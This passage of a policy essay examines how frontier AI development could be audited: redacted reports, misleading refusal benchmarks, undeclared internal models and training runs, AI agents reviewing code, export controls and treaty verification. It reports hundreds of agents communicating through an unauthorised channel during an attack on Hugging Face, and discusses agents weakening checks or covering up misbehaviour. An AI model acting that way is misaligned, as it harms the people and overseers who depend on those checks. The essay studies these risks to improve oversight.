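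Readers can't tell whether a redaction protects a method or the company's reputation. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also found that Anthropic's public August report understated the acceleration at the time, so the company's own summary is not a reliable substitute for the redacted text. Letting a government body read the full text would solve much of this problem without publishing a roadmap. One suggestion, which thezvi endorses, is for Congress to subpoena the full text.

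### Requirements nobody can write, and behaviour nobody tested

Even with full access, a regulator would still need to define safe behaviour. Rules based on easily measured numbers can make matters worse. In November 2026 Anthropic said that a model that refuses every question about suicide and self-harm would do well on a test of refusals while failing people in a crisis (Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*). A regulator that set a minimum refusal rate would encourage developers to build such a model.

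Kinne (2026) makes a broader form of the argument in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*. Measures of consistency and error need a well-defined target, such as the right answer to an exam question. She argues that they can't establish whether a model's outputs still match reality in open-ended use, where no such target exists. This goes a little far, since people can judge samples of open-ended work, but doing so is slower and less consistent than marking against an answer key.

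Even a well-defined requirement covers far more situations than anyone can test. Anthropic warns that a model may handle the first message in a conversation properly but respond badly by the fifth. If a tester sorts messages into just 20 kinds, a five-message conversation can follow 20⁵, or 3.2 million, different sequences. Testing a sample of these can estimate how often ordinary users will encounter a failure, but someone determined to cause one will search for a sequence that does.

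Groups of agents also make oversight harder. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that hundreds of agents eventually joined the attack on Hugging Face after finding an unauthorised way to communicate. Testing one agent alone would not have shown what they did together. Ryan Greenblatt, who investigated the incident, said afterwards that good ways to understand the aims and activity of so many agents were lacking.

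### Use before release, and runs nobody declared

Most evaluations and certificates cover models that customers can use, but developers often use their best models internally first. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said that the company had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June. A check triggered by general release would have come four months after the first internal use.

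According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, the acceleration that METR measured came from unreleased systems. Three of them, known to METR as Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training between July and October. An internal model may have access to the company's code, its computing clusters and the training of its successor, so it could do damage that a chatbot on a public website could not.

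One answer is to assess the company at regular intervals instead of assessing each product at launch. METR tried this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company provided its most capable internal model, the model's unedited chains of thought, and information on how staff used and monitored AI. Each also decided which non-public facts METR could disclose. This approach matches the risk better, but it can only cover the models that a company shows the assessor.

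Every tool for checking a training run starts from that run's own records, so finding a model that the company hasn't disclosed requires a different method. An auditor can look for missing computing time. Olmo 3's pretraining used about 980,000 processor-hours. At the same speed, a run of 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for the most capable models, would need roughly 8.5 million processor-hours, or 10,000 processors for five weeks. That is a tenth of the processors at a company with 100,000 of them. An auditor who compared the cluster's capacity with the declared jobs would notice the gap only if they knew the combined total of idle time, failed jobs and small experiments to within a few per cent.

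In March 2025 METR advised the US government to prepare for requiring companies to report training runs above some scale. This requirement would make failing to report such a run an offence, which would give employees a specific violation to report, but it would not by itself reveal a concealed run.

### When AI agents write the code and run the checks

The amount of code to check is growing quickly. Kwa (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If people still spent the same total time reading code, they would have an eighth as much time for each line.

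AI agents can make up much of the difference. They can run a test on every reward environment instead of a sample, try each setting of a framework, and repeat the whole procedure after every library update. Auditors need them too. METR has struggled to hire enough researchers, even though it secured about $71 million in commitments in six months. The three people who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged that the agents had considerably worse judgement than human researchers. Greenblatt found the agents' output often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

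Adding more agents doesn't fix this if they make the same mistakes. Suppose an agent that reviews code misses 10% of faults, and half of those are faults that no copy of the same model would recognise. Two independent reviewers would together miss 1%. Two copies of this one miss

$$0.05+0.95\times\left(\frac{0.05}{0.95}\right)^2\approx0.053$$

or 5.3%, and no number of further copies can bring the figure below 5%. If the same model also wrote the code, a misunderstanding of the specification may appear in the program, the test and the review. A checker from another developer helps, though models trained on similar text probably share some blind spots. References that come from outside the model, such as an exact formula or a physical measurement, help more.

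An agent may also weaken a check instead of passing it. It could do this without any hidden aim if someone told it to get a job running and a failed test was blocking the job. Plumbline's fixed pass and fail rules guard against this, but they are not enough if the agent chooses the inputs or writes the summary that a person reads. A sound arrangement would keep the checker, its thresholds and its logs where the agent can't write to them, select samples through a random process outside the agent's control, and require someone other than the agent's operator to approve exceptions. METR argued in October 2026 that developers should treat the tools that record what agents do as security-critical infrastructure, since agents could cover up misbehaviour.

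The drawback of rigid rules is that a false alarm would stop work until a person looked at it. It is reasonable to let an agent propose a new limit and explain why, but letting it apply that limit to its own work removes the independence that made the check useful.

### Could governments control the tools?

Governments sometimes limit a technology by restricting something that everyone needs to make it. Chip-design software looks like a good candidate because three companies, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, supply most of it. In late May 2025 the US Commerce Department told them they needed licences to sell it to customers in China. It dropped the requirement in early July as part of a trade deal.

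The restriction had force because chip designers need continuing support from their tool suppliers. Licences expire, and factories issue rule files for particular tools and expect designers to check layouts with factory-approved tools. Control was still imperfect. In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty to export violations over earlier sales to a Chinese military university. The restriction also lasted only six weeks, which was too short to show whether customers would have run out of workarounds or switched to Chinese suppliers.

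AI training software offers much less leverage. PyTorch and Megatron-LM are free to download, nobody can recall the existing copies, and large developers write much of the rest themselves. Restricting the checking tools would achieve even less. Coding agents can already help build competitive tools, as vibecheck showed, so a developer denied one tool could probably write another. Even a successful restriction would do little for safety, because the developer would keep training, with more undetected faults.

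Governments can make better use of these tools by requiring them in contracts or licences than by withholding them. A public buyer could require proof that reward code never received the chains of thought, and a regulator could refuse a licence without it. The contract or the law would provide the leverage, and the tool would make it possible to test whether the developer had met the condition. For stopping a training run altogether, controlling chips works better than controlling software, because few companies can make chips and nobody can copy one over the internet.

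### Tools that also speed up capability work

A bug that ruins a training run delays a dangerous model as surely as a useful one. If faults waste a share w of a developer's computing time, preventing them multiplies the useful part by

$$\frac{1}{1-w}$$

If a developer wastes a tenth of its resources, eliminating that waste gains it 11%. This one-time gain is small compared with the doubling of pace that METR estimated at Anthropic.

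Supporters of this work can point out that developers already have a strong incentive to build tools that save them money, so public versions add little speed at the frontier but give auditors and smaller teams tools they would otherwise lack. Many other checks save no computing time. Finding out whether graders can see a model's reasoning, or recording where its data came from, doesn't raise the model's test scores either. Safety research also needs correct code, because when a new alignment method fails, researchers have to know whether the fault is in the idea or the code.

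The best reply concerns people's attention rather than computing time. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them, with some signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger part. If the need for people to check the agents' code partly limits autonomous work, a trusted automatic checker would remove that limit. The benefit would then be a faster rate of progress, which does compound.

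The concern about speed is real for automatic proofs and gradient comparisons, which make it safe to accept training code that nobody has read. It hardly applies to audits of reward code, provenance records or comparisons between the tested and served models. Funders who worry about speed have good reason to prefer these tools, which developers are also less likely to fund on their own.

### Verifying an international agreement

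Verification is hardest between treaty partners, since each has to assume that the other may cheat with its own government's help. They could most easily agree to limit the size of training runs, because counting operations doesn't require a definition of harm. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check such a limit. Each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model weights it held in memory, and inspectors would examine a random sample of chips. The owner would then have to show which declared run produced each fingerprint, and inspectors could repeat part of that run.

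The sampling works well for chips that inspectors know about. Suppose a country has registered a million chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them for a forbidden run. Inspecting 300 at random gives a

$$1-0.99^{300}\approx95\%$$

chance of finding at least one, provided the stored fingerprints survive. If the 10,000 chips are missing from the register, the chance is zero however many of the others inspectors examine. The agreement therefore depends on tracking chips from the factory, with an error well below 1% in this example. Chips sold before tracking began would be a particular problem.

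Checking a training run by repeating part of it requires data and weights that no government would want to hand to a rival. Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid sharing them, but they are far too slow for a whole training run. Attestation is fast, but it requires both sides to trust whoever made the chips, and a country that buys chips from its rival has little reason to do so. A shared facility might be acceptable if both sides had inspected its hardware and it had no outside connection. It would still have to reproduce results from different chips exactly, which researchers have so far shown mostly for small models or short runs.

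Reinforcement learning makes training even harder to distinguish from serving customers, because much of its computation consists of generating attempts at tasks, which looks the same from the outside. A country could present a forbidden training run as a busy chatbot service unless inspectors could also see whether the model's weights were changing.

The limit would also become less effective over time. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration at Anthropic, so counting only operations under a treaty would have revealed nothing unusual while progress doubled. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a limit left unchanged for two years would allow models that would originally have needed nine times as much computation. Negotiators would have to lower the limit regularly, and each reduction would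 bring more clusters, including smaller ones, under inspection.

A ban on very large training runs over the next few years is therefore the easiest kind of agreement to verify, and its reliability would depend more on the chip register than on any of the software.
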